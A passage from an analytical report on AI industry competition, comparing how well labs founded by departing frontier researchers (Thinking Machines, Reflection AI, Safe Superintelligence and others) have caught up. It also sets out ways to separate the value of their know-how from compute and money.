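Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has caught up. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 a score of 54, which tied Meta with SpaceXAI for third among American labs, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so no Microsoft or Amazon model can have scored as high. In November, the four highest-scoring models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

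Google had also rehired Noam Shazeer in August 2024, along with some of the researchers at Character.AI, the chatbot company he had co-founded, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, which reached the top of several rankings in spring 2025. But Google already had a frontier lab, so his contribution is impossible to isolate.

Meta got closer to the frontier than Microsoft or Amazon. One reason may be that its recruits had more recent knowledge, since they came straight from labs that were then in the lead. Inflection's and Adept's founders had left DeepMind, OpenAI and Google by 2022, before GPT-4 and reasoning models, and had since worked with much less compute. The other likely reason is that Meta had no partner whose frontier models it could sell, so it prioritized its own model over almost everything else. Three companies are too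 few to show which reason mattered more.

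## Labs founded since 2024: famous founders, large sums, slower results

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon brought departing researchers into companies that already owned plenty of chips. Since 2024 other well-known researchers have left large companies to found start-ups that journalists call neolabs. These start-ups have experienced people and a lot of investors' money, but so far none has come near the frontier.

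The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded in two years, which together raised $23 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code. The $23 billion would cover about five and a half months of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

The table lists five of the best-known neolabs.

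| Lab | Founded | Best-known founder's former post | Money raised | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Early 2024 | Ioannis Antonoglou, researcher at Google DeepMind | About $2 billion | Beam |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist of OpenAI | $7 billion to $8 billion | None known |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Mira Murati, chief technology officer of OpenAI | At least $2 billion | The Inkling family |
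| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist of Meta | $1.03 billion | None known |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | David Silver, head of reinforcement learning at DeepMind | $1.1 billion | None known |

### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Murati announced in September 2024 that she was leaving OpenAI. She founded Thinking Machines the following February with Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, according to Contrary Research. Zoph had led post-training research at OpenAI, Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and worked on reinforcement learning there, and Weng had run safety research. Few start-ups have had a team with more experience turning a raw language model into a useful assistant.

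In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. That October it released its first product, Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune open-weight models without managing the chips. The hedge fund Bridgewater used Tinker to train an open model on the firm's financial know-how. The two companies reported that the model scored 84.7% on financial reasoning tests, beating the best closed models at less than a tenth of the cost.

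Inkling, the company's first general-purpose model, came out on 15 July 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, about 41 billion of them active at a time. Pretraining on 45 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. That is roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and the same as its estimate for Mistral Large. At the chip prices used earlier, the run would have cost $15 million to $23 million, or about 1% of the seed round. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and experiments.

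Thinking Machines said that Inkling "is not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 41 points on its index, the highest score of any American open-weight model and three points more than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. But Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best Chinese open-weight model that month, scored 51, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

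Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with eight other models. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.7% | 29.4% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| GPQA | 87.2% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 77.6% | 76.8% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
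| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 51.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, Elo) | 1,238 | 1,009 | 1,514 | 1,760 |

### What Inkling took from Kimi and DeepSeek

Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models to help write the first examples for Inkling's post-training. Large-scale reinforcement learning followed, according to The Indian Express. Inkling scored within a point of Kimi on the first three tests and well above it on the two that involve long tasks with software. We would expect these results if the Kimi data gave Inkling its start and the lab's own reinforcement learning added the rest. The evidence is only suggestive, since Inkling and Kimi are similar in size and Nemotron 3 Ultra got a similar GPQA score.

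Murati's team included people who had run post-training at OpenAI, but they could not lawfully use OpenAI's datasets or its models' outputs. They presumably knew what good post-training data looked like but still had to produce some, and Kimi, a Chinese model, gave them a quick and lawful way to do so. The company has said that its next model will use only its own post-training data.

Other parts of Inkling are public too. *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026) traces Inkling's mixture-of-experts design to DeepSeek V3. Thinking Machines trained the model's large matrices with Muon, a published procedure that DeepSeek also uses. Raschka describes one less common feature, small convolutions that mix information between neighbouring tokens, but the company published no experiment that isolates their effect. The departing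 researchers' private knowledge may have gone mostly into data and reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't inspect.

### The nine-month claim

Press coverage of Inkling presented Thinking Machines' speed as a selling point. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI took about five years to release a product and earn money from it and Anthropic took roughly three, while Murati's lab says it took about nine months. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a different claim, that the company developed Inkling from scratch in less than nine months.

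Both claims could be true, but neither means the lab had a general-purpose model nine months after its founding. Tinker came out eight months after the company was founded in February 2025, which fits a claim about having something to sell. Inkling came out after 17 months. The claim about Inkling can be true only if work on the model started around October 2025, when the company was eight months old and had already raised its money. The post-training must have taken even less time, because Moonshot didn't release Kimi K2.5 until late January 2026.

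Nine months is fast for a model of this size, though Meta took the same time to build the much stronger Muse Spark. It is less impressive compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI had to work out how to make a commercial language model at all and Anthropic had no strong open-weight model to learn from. Thinking Machines took 17 months from founding to first release and Anthropic took about 26, but Anthropic had held Claude back for about a year, and Claude was much closer to the frontier of its day.

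### The second generation

Thinking Machines improved its models quickly after July. At the end of that month it released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the team began training it after Inkling, so it could change the data mix and training recipe. The team also used Inkling as the teacher model, then ran two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Inkling-Small scored 31.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, two points above Inkling, though it had less factual knowledge.

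Inkling 2 Small followed on 5 November, with 594 billion parameters and 17 billion active. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points, 18 more than Inkling-Small on the same version of the index. Its score on AutomationBench, the test of multi-step office tasks, rose from 5% to 46%. Part of the gain came from letting the model work longer. It wrote about four times as many tokens per task as Inkling-Small and cost almost six times as much to run.

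Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the model's improvement to more efficient pretraining and a single large reinforcement learning run that included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. On many of them, an AI grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code passed the tests. If the company kept its promise to stop using other labs' models for post-training data, this improvement is better evidence of the team's skill than Inkling was.

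Inkling 2 Small was still 34 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 and 15 behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, though only one behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis expected it to become the best open-weight model from outside China once Thinking Machines released the weights, which the company had held back for safety tests. In Thinking Machines' own table of coding and AI research tests, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat Inkling 2 Small on four of the five tests with scores for both models.

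The lab's most original release may be Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that came out on 20 November and can run on a laptop. Half of its 24 layers process each token three times, so the model does more computation without more parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) scored it at 20, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, and estimated that the Qwen model used about 2.8 times as much compute per task. But GPT-6 Luna, a small closed model from OpenAI, the founders' former employer, scored 28 and cost users $0.15 a task, against $0.59 for Inkling 2 Mini.

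### Staff who went back

The company built these later models without half of its original founders. Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, also from the founding team. According to reports the next day, two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been working on the hiring for several weeks.

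A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff told Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Neolabs can give founders shares that may one day be worth billions, but they can't match the cash that OpenAI, Google and Meta pay. Shares in Google or Meta are also easier to sell. The same researcher said that unclear product plans had frustrated some staff, but that the lab had since resolved this. Kahn and Goldman add that neolabs may struggle to get enough chips for the research their staff want to do.

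The researcher also suggested that Simo saw a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising, since venture capitalists dislike seeing founders leave. The lab had been in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion. If the suggestion is right, a high offer to someone leaving a lab is weaker evidence of what that person knows than assumed in the earlier discussion of pay, because part of the money is meant to hurt a competitor. The returning researchers' knowledge of OpenAI's methods was also more than a year old, so OpenAI presumably wanted their ability and anything they had learned since.

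The departures don't seem to have stopped the lab. Soumith Chintala, who co-created the widely used PyTorch software at Meta, replaced Zoph as chief technology officer, and by July the lab employed about 200 people. If work on Inkling began in October, Zoph and Metz were there for at most its first three months. The larger gain came with Inkling 2 Small, ten months after they left. As at xAI, the remaining staff and new recruits were able to continue the work, although we can't know how much better the lab would have done if its founders had stayed.

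Anthropic did not face this problem in its early years, when no rival was paying researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to switch. Chinese labs largely avoid it too since, as Kahn and Goldman point out, they don't compete for the same people. A team's collective know-how is worth less if a richer company can break up the team within a year, which may be one reason DeepSeek and Moonshot have done better than American neolabs with more famous founders.

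### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind to found Reflection AI in early 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Laskin had worked on the Gemini models. Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors including Nvidia. It later held talks about raising another $2.5 billion at a $25 billion valuation.

In October 2026 it released Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agents, about two and a half years after its founding and a year after that funding round. According to Business Standard, the company said Beam performs about as well as GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests and costs less than many competitors.

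GLM-5.2 was a modest target by then. Zhipu had released it by early July and replaced it with GLM-5.3 by September. In Yaroslavvb's analysis, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the frontier at release, so a model that only matched it in October was at least six months behind. Open models also usually look best on reasoning tests. FutureSearch judged Beam to be far behind both the leading closed models and the best open ones.

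Reflection's advantage over most neolabs is its computing power. It has signed billion-dollar deals with SpaceX and with Nebius, a cloud company. It also took part in an American-brokered agreement to build AI for South Korea, which suggests it may find customers among governments that don't want Chinese models. Beam probably came too early to show what the team can do with this much compute.

### Safe Superintelligence

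Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised the most money of the five labs but has shown the least work. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a month after he left OpenAI. It raised $1 billion within four months. Gross, its chief executive, moved to Meta in 2025.

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which The Economist put at $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the deal will increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the lab had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia said it had invested after a rare look at SSI's secret research and that the lab had reached significant milestones. Nvidia knows the field well, but it also sells the chips, and Globes, an Israeli business newspaper,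 thought SSI would probably return the money by buying Nvidia's processors.

A month later Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose Atreides fund had invested in SSI, expected the company's first language model by early the following week. It also reported speculation that the model could learn continuously by changing its weights as it reads, which ordinary language models don't do after training. FutureSearch noted in October that no launch had followed, and SSI seems not to have released a model since.

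SSI's silence is hard to interpret. It said at the start that it would build nothing for sale until it had a safe superintelligence, and Sutskever has said that it might wait for a fundamental advance in making models safer and more controllable. Anthropic also kept a strong model to itself for a year. Until July 2026, SSI had perhaps a tenth of the compute it will get from the Nvidia deal, and Globes put its staff at just over 50, so it could hardly have trained many large models. Still, after more than two years, outsiders have no reason to think that its founders' knowledge has produced a frontier model, and the only people who have seen its research have a financial stake in the company.

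### Labs that aim at something else

Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs and Discovery Loop mostly do not aim to build general chat models. Silver, who founded Ineffable, has argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience rather than from human text. Investors valued the lab at $5.1 billion in April 2026, and it has since named six co-founders. LeCun, who started AMI Labs after leaving Meta, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. He wants to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. AMI raised $1.03 billion before it had a public model.

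Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate the cycle of experiments in machine-learning research. It could become important without releasing a chatbot if its tools let a small team find better training methods as quickly as a large lab does. But FutureSearch thinks the company is highly unlikely to have a frontier model for many years.

These labs aren't trying to rebuild their founders' former employers' models, so we can't use them to judge whether departing researchers could. Their founders are using their reputations to raise money for ideas that Google and Meta had less interest in. In this respect, the labs resemble the disk drive spin-offs that Agarwal and colleagues studied.

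### Why the newer labs have been slower

The frontier is now much further away for new labs. When Thinking Machines started in February 2025, the best GPQA score that a lab reported for a public model was Grok 3's 84.6%. Inkling scored 87.2%, so Murati's lab passed the February 2025 frontier within 17 months, at least on this test. A lab that did the same in 2023 might have been close to the leaders, but by July 2026 Murati's lab was 19 points behind them. Old knowledge also lost value quickly. At RAND's rate of algorithmic progress, a team still using the best methods of February 2025 would have needed more than four times as much compute as its rivals by the time Inkling came out.

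Catching up also costs far more than it used to. Thinking Machines' $2 billion seed round would have covered Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for more than four years at the 2023 rate, the year before Anthropic matched GPT-4. It would have covered less than three weeks of Anthropic's spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

As with Mistral, the lab is probably limited by how many experiments and how much reinforcement learning it can pay for, not by the cost of the final training run. If Thinking Machines had spent half of its seed round on renting H100s for a year, it could have rented about 40,000 to 57,000 of them, roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. By the formula Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, a lab with equally good staff and a twentieth of the research compute finds better methods about a quarter as fast. But, as Kahn and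 Goldman mention, neolabs have few customers to serve, so they can use nearly all their chips for research.

Much of the compute came too late to affect the models released so far. Thinking Machines signed a deal with Nvidia in March 2026 for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips, about as much power as Meta's Prometheus data centre draws, but it trained Inkling on older GB300 chips. It also reportedly has a multibillion-dollar deal with Google Cloud, according to Axios. SSI's order-of-magnitude increase in compute dates from July. Models trained on these new clusters will be a much fairer test of the founders than the 2026 models.

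Money and timing explain only part of the difference. DeepSeek and Moonshot also have far less compute than the American leaders, yet they have stayed closer to them. Thinking Machines had raised about four times the minimum that analysts estimate DeepSeek spent on hardware, but it was ten points behind the best Chinese open model at about the age when DeepSeek came close to the frontier. DeepSeek had the advantage of starting when the frontier was cheaper to reach, and it had High-Flyer's chips and engineers from the start. It was also able to keep its team together, while Thinking Machines lost half of its founders within a year.

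The choice of goals is a good explanation for the slower results at AMI Labs, Ineffable and Discovery Loop, and a partial one at Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines spent some of its first year on Tinker and on what it calls interaction models, which are built for natural conversation. In May 2026 it previewed one that responded less than 0.4 seconds after a speaker finished, much faster than a rival Google model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But being unable to reach the highest score may also lead a lab to say it isn't chasing it, as was partly the case with Mistral. Axios reported that Thinking Machines was already training more powerful successors to Inkling, and the lab's large gain in November suggests that it cares about general ability as well as customisation. Goals explain less about Reflection's results, since it compares its model directly with the leading open ones.

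FutureSearch has estimated when these labs will have a frontier model. It gives Reflection a 10% chance by June 2028 and a 25% chance by September 2029, with a median date of October 2031. For Ineffable, the median is 2036, with a substantial chance that it never has one. FutureSearch moved several estimates later after considering how hard it is for any challenger to match richer rivals. It also accounts for the chance that a larger company buys the lab first.

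These are one forecaster's guesses, and they may be too pessimistic. Meta went from a failed release to fourth place on the Artificial Analysis index in a year, and xAI led the index 28 months after its founding. Both had far more compute than Reflection, but Reflection is now buying compute from the company that xAI became part of. Thinking Machines' 18-point gain also came after FutureSearch's October assessment. Still, no lab founded since 2024 has released a near-frontier model, which is consistent with the forecasts.

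## How to separate know-how from compute and money

The neolabs may have been slow to produce results because their founders brought little useful know-how, or because they brought a lot but had too few chips to keep up. Telling which explanation is right requires measuring know-how and compute in the same unit.

### What is left after compute and release date

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations it took to train a network to match AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012. This took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

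Better methods and bigger training runs both raise effective compute, so one formula can cover both:

capability = k × log(training compute × algorithmic efficiency)

The constant k sets how much capability a lab gains from a given multiplication of its effective compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family with the same recipe at different sizes, so score differences within a family should come from compute alone. Given k, one can calculate another model's algorithmic efficiency from its score and training compute.

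Part of a lab's efficiency comes from research published by the time it trains a model, which any lab can use. A lab's residual is the part of its score that its training compute and release date don't explain. If departing researchers bring valuable know-how, their new lab should have a high residual.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how the calculation works. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. This example assumes the two models are equally capable, which is a little generous to R1. R1 came out four months later, and at RAND's threefold yearly gain the whole field would have become 1.4 times as efficient in that time. Dividing ten by 1.4 leaves a factor of seven, which is DeepSeek's residual relative to OpenAI. But if o1 took 10²⁶ FLOP, the residual is 17, because any error in a compute estimate changes the residual by the same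 factor. Either way, DeepSeek had a high residual with few if any leavers.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies a similar method to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It regresses each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on its training compute, release period and developer. Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and the developer explained 14% to 18%. Almost half of the variation was specific to individual models. Even within the same company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

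The table converts the results for ten developers into compute. A value of 10 means the developer needed a tenth of the compute a small developer would have needed for the same score.

| Developer | Estimated efficiency | Clearly different from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 60 | Yes |
| Microsoft | About 60 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
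| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |

Nvidia and Microsoft rank far ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which suggests that know-how from frontier labs isn't the main source of these differences. The two companies are probably ahead because of how they made their small models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger Nvidia model and then distilling from it. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. The small models' totals leave out the compute used to train these teacher models, so both companies look extremely efficient.

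The estimates for the frontier labs are also too uncertain to use. If we take Anthropic's standard error at face value, the lab's true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to almost 400.

### What else the residual contains

Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, fine-tuning methods and teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce". That makes sense for comparing companies, but it is a problem for finding out what departing researchers brought, because a lab can buy a dataset or distil a rival's model without hiring anyone from that rival. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for a related reason: a student model's training compute understates the total compute needed to produce it.

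Training for particular tests also raises the residual. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with hard mathematics problems, the gap between a company's most and least efficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, which suggests that some developers had targeted mathematics. The choice of test can also reverse a lab's advantage. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better at fixing software bugs, and worse on a test that uses images, than their overall ability predicted, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

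The residual also includes the results of experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress. If so, a rich lab's better methods come partly from its spending on compute, and subtracting the compute of its final training run leaves that effect in the residual.

Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which seems to conflict with Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent gains. Much of the conflict may come from which models Mertens's team counted. They left out ten reasoning models because their data didn't cover the compute such models use while answering. The best remaining model was GPT-4.5, at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure that must be an outsider's guess because OpenAI hasn't published one.

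Excluding reasoning models leaves out progress that pretraining loss doesn't measure. According to Kaplan's own figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. With the reasoning models added back, frontier progress in Mertens and colleagues' data depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

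### Converting a compute gap into months

To convert a compute gap into time, we can ask how long the field takes to improve its methods by the same factor:

months = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

A lab with a tenth of a rival's training compute needs methods ten times as efficient to match it. The field takes about 25 months to improve that much at the threefold yearly gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use for 2012 to 2023, or about 15 months at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year.

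A head start in time can also be converted into compute. Shlegeris valued inside information at 2.5 months, which is equivalent to about 1.3 times the compute at the lower rate (3^(2.5/12)) and about 1.5 times at the higher rate. Neither comes close to making up for a tenfold gap in compute.

If departing researchers save a new lab a year of failed experiments, that is worth having three to six times the compute, so a tenfold compute gap shrinks to between 3.3-fold and 1.7-fold. The table shows how many months of progress would make up for compute gaps of different sizes, and how many months a lab would still have to make up if its researchers had saved it a year.

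| Compute gap | Months at 3× a year | Months at 6× a year | Left after saving a year, at 3× | Left after saving a year, at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 10 | 6 | None | None |
| Tenfold | 25 | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| Twentyfold | 33 | 20 | 21 | 8 |
| Thirtyfold | 37 | 23 | 25 | 11 |

The first row roughly matches Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Thinking Machines and Mistral are closer to the last two rows relative to Anthropic, though those gaps are in total compute rather than training-run compute. A year of know-how could plausibly have kept Anthropic level with OpenAI, but would have left the other two well behind Anthropic.

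### How far to trust the conversion

The yearly rate is the weakest part. Ho and colleagues' range is from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Two of their Llama families gave fivefold and fourfold, and the third, Llama 3.1, gave twentyfold, a result they distrust. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all between threefold and fourfold. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective over about 20 months, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But in their regression, all of that gain came between the first and second release periods, and none between the second and third. Labs kept learning in 2024, so a figure like this is only a rough guide.

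MIRI's much higher estimate would shorten a tenfold gap to between seven and ten months, but only for a lab that is satisfied with matching last year's best model.

The pace of algorithmic progress may also have changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace of algorithmic progress had doubled, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and 2.5 months of inside knowledge would be worth 1.6 times the compute. Faster progress makes a compute gap shorter in months and a head start more valuable, but it also makes know-how go out of date sooner.

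The conversion assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues assumed this because they had too little data to test it. The assumption would not hold for scale-dependent methods of the kind Davidson describes, so a new lab with a small cluster may gain less than the table implies.

It also describes months of algorithmic progress, which are not the same as months of lag behind the frontier, because the leaders' training runs have been growing as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that growth at about fivefold a year, which together with algorithmic progress raises effective compute at the frontier about 15-fold a year. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods would be about ten months behind. Ho and colleagues' figures give about eight. CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight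 months behind, roughly what we would expect if DeepSeek had a tenth of the leaders' compute and methods about as good as theirs, wherever it got them.

That calculation would need changing if training runs have stopped growing. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure of under 10²⁶ operations for most of its 2026 models includes post-training, though a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. If the frontier now advances mainly through better methods, a tenfold gap means a lag closer to the 15 to 25 months in the table.

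### How long a head start lasts

The founders' head start over public knowledge also shrinks with time. Suppose they know everything the leader knows when they leave, and the public learns it a year later. Their new lab has equally good staff but a tenth of the leader's research compute. By the formula Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, the lab then finds new methods at about 35% of the leader's pace, so it falls behind by about two-thirds of a month every month. After about 18 months it is a year behind the leader, the same as a lab that relied on public knowledge. If the public were only 2.5 months behind the leader, the founders' advantage would be gone in under four months.

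Mistral's early lead over labs without such founders lasted at most about two years, which is close to the first case. Real labs also learn from their rivals, so this is an illustration, not an estimate.

### Why the successes mislead

A list of famous successes greatly overstates how often departing researchers catch up. The Economist counted 29 neolabs, and adding Anthropic, Inflection, xAI and Mistral makes 33. Of these, only Anthropic and xAI have had a model as good as the best public one, though some of the others never aimed for that and many are young.

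The comparison group has the same problem. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are the best of many Chinese developers, so comparing them with Thinking Machines compares the winners of one group with a single member of another. Finding out whether leavers help would require a list of every lab that tried to build a large general model, including those that gave up, such as Aleph Alpha.

Because investors back the strongest teams, departing researchers' know-how looks more valuable than it is. It looks less valuable than it is when a lab raises billions on its founders' reputations and then struggles.

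A fixed benchmark score is easier to reach for labs that start later. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score, first reached by January 2023, fell 50-fold over the period they studied. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Measuring a lab's lag behind the best model of the day avoids most of this bias, but it puts recent labs at a disadvantage because the frontier is moving faster.

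There are also very few cases. Even if three labs with leavers all succeeded and three without them all failed, chance alone would produce that split one time in 20, and the real record is much less tidy.

### Two statistical studies of hiring

Studies of thousands of companies avoid the problem of small samples. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 535 million job records in 58 countries. It identifies AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for 213 terms, then maps moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It scores each company with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it recruits from companies that are themselves central in the network.

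One study compared each company with itself in other years, allowing for assets, cash and the number of people employed in AI and other jobs. When a company's network position was one standard deviation higher, the company was worth about 2.3% more the following year. The link with earnings was weaker, at about 1.3%, and could be chance. The study also matched each company whose position had suddenly improved with a similar company whose position had not. The companies that improved were worth about 10% more on average in the years that followed. Their revenue rose too, but there was no clear gain in profit.

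This may mean that recruits bring valuable knowledge. But Li and colleagues note that workers and investors may both be drawn to companies with good prospects, in which case the hires didn't cause the rise in value.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried harder to deal with this problem. They identified 1.2 million AI workers in about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. For each of 3,502 public companies, they calculated the share of staff working in AI at the firms from which it had recruited AI workers. They then estimated how sales changed with that share, after allowing for materials, capital and labour. The effect was positive but small, around 0.5% by their measure.

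Good companies might choose to recruit from AI-heavy firms, so Wang and colleagues looked for influences on hiring unrelated to how good a company is. One was how strictly American states enforce noncompete agreements, which affects who is free to move. The estimated effect of this hiring was still positive and larger than before, but they drew conclusions only about its direction.

In the same study, recruits from firms with few layers of management and a habit of running experiments brought most of the benefit. Once the analysis accounted for those traits, the amount of AI work at the old employer no longer mattered. This fits the idea that people carry ways of working as well as facts. Frontier labs probably have a stronger habit of running experiments than most companies.

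Neither study measures how good anyone's models are. Stock-market value and sales depend on many things besides model quality, and most of the AI workers in the data don't train large models. The ten American companies that Li and colleagues found most central in 2022 included Walmart, General Motors and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not listed companies, so their results are missing from both studies. Li and colleagues' data also end in 2022, before most of the labs in this report had released anything.

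### The labs in a grid

A smaller comparison can look at models directly. The grid below sorts labs by whether many of their senior researchers came from frontier labs and whether they had a lot of compute, meaning at least about a third as much as OpenAI at the time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives rough figures for the end of 2025, and placements for earlier dates are judgements.

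| | Much compute | Little compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Many leavers** | Anthropic since 2024; xAI until early 2026; Meta since mid-2025 | Anthropic before 2024; Mistral; Inflection; Thinking Machines; Reflection AI; Safe Superintelligence |
| **Few leavers** | Meta before mid-2025; xAI since its founders left | DeepSeek; Moonshot; Zhipu; MiniMax |

Microsoft and Amazon are missing because outsiders don't know how much of each company's compute the teams it hired could use. xAI's second placement is the least certain, since some of its remaining staff may also have come from frontier labs.

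Comparing Anthropic with DeepSeek tells us little about know-how, because the two differ both in compute and in how many of their researchers came from frontier labs. Comparing Anthropic with Mistral helps show the effect of compute, because researchers who left frontier labs founded both, although they left different labs. Evidence about what departing researchers contribute has to come from labs with similar compute but different staff.

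Mistral and Zhipu in early 2024 are the closest match. Their models had almost the same training compute and MMLU score, and therefore almost the same residual on that test. The comparison relies on one test and two compute estimates, and it doesn't account for Mistral's faster progress.

Thinking Machines and the Chinese labs are a weaker match because they started at different times and the Chinese labs may have gained a lot from distillation.

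Among labs with a lot of compute, the best comparisons are of a single company before and after its staff changed. Meta's improvement after it hired new staff suggests that know-how matters, but xAI's recovery after its founders left suggests the opposite. Both companies also changed several other things at the same time.

### Better tests

A better test would compare the change in a lab's lag after a group leaves with the change over the same period at similar labs that lost nobody. Researchers would need to wait until the models the group had worked on were released, which can take six months or more. They should also favour departures unrelated to the lab's performance, such as Greg Yang leaving xAI because of illness.

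If a parent lab doesn't slow down after researchers leave, that is weak evidence that they took nothing useful, because both labs can end up with the same know-how. OpenAI lost much of the team behind GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021 and still built GPT-4. Its remaining staff, code and documents preserved much of what the leavers knew.

Another test would compare many labs with equal compute to see whether those with more leavers have higher residuals. Variation between models makes this difficult. Given the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within companies, the usual sample-size formula implies that researchers would need roughly 240 to 630 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 2.5-month head start, but only about 10 to 27 to detect a year's head start. Models from the same lab are not independent, so the true numbers are higher. With the few labs that exist, such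 a test could probably find a large advantage from leavers but not a small one.

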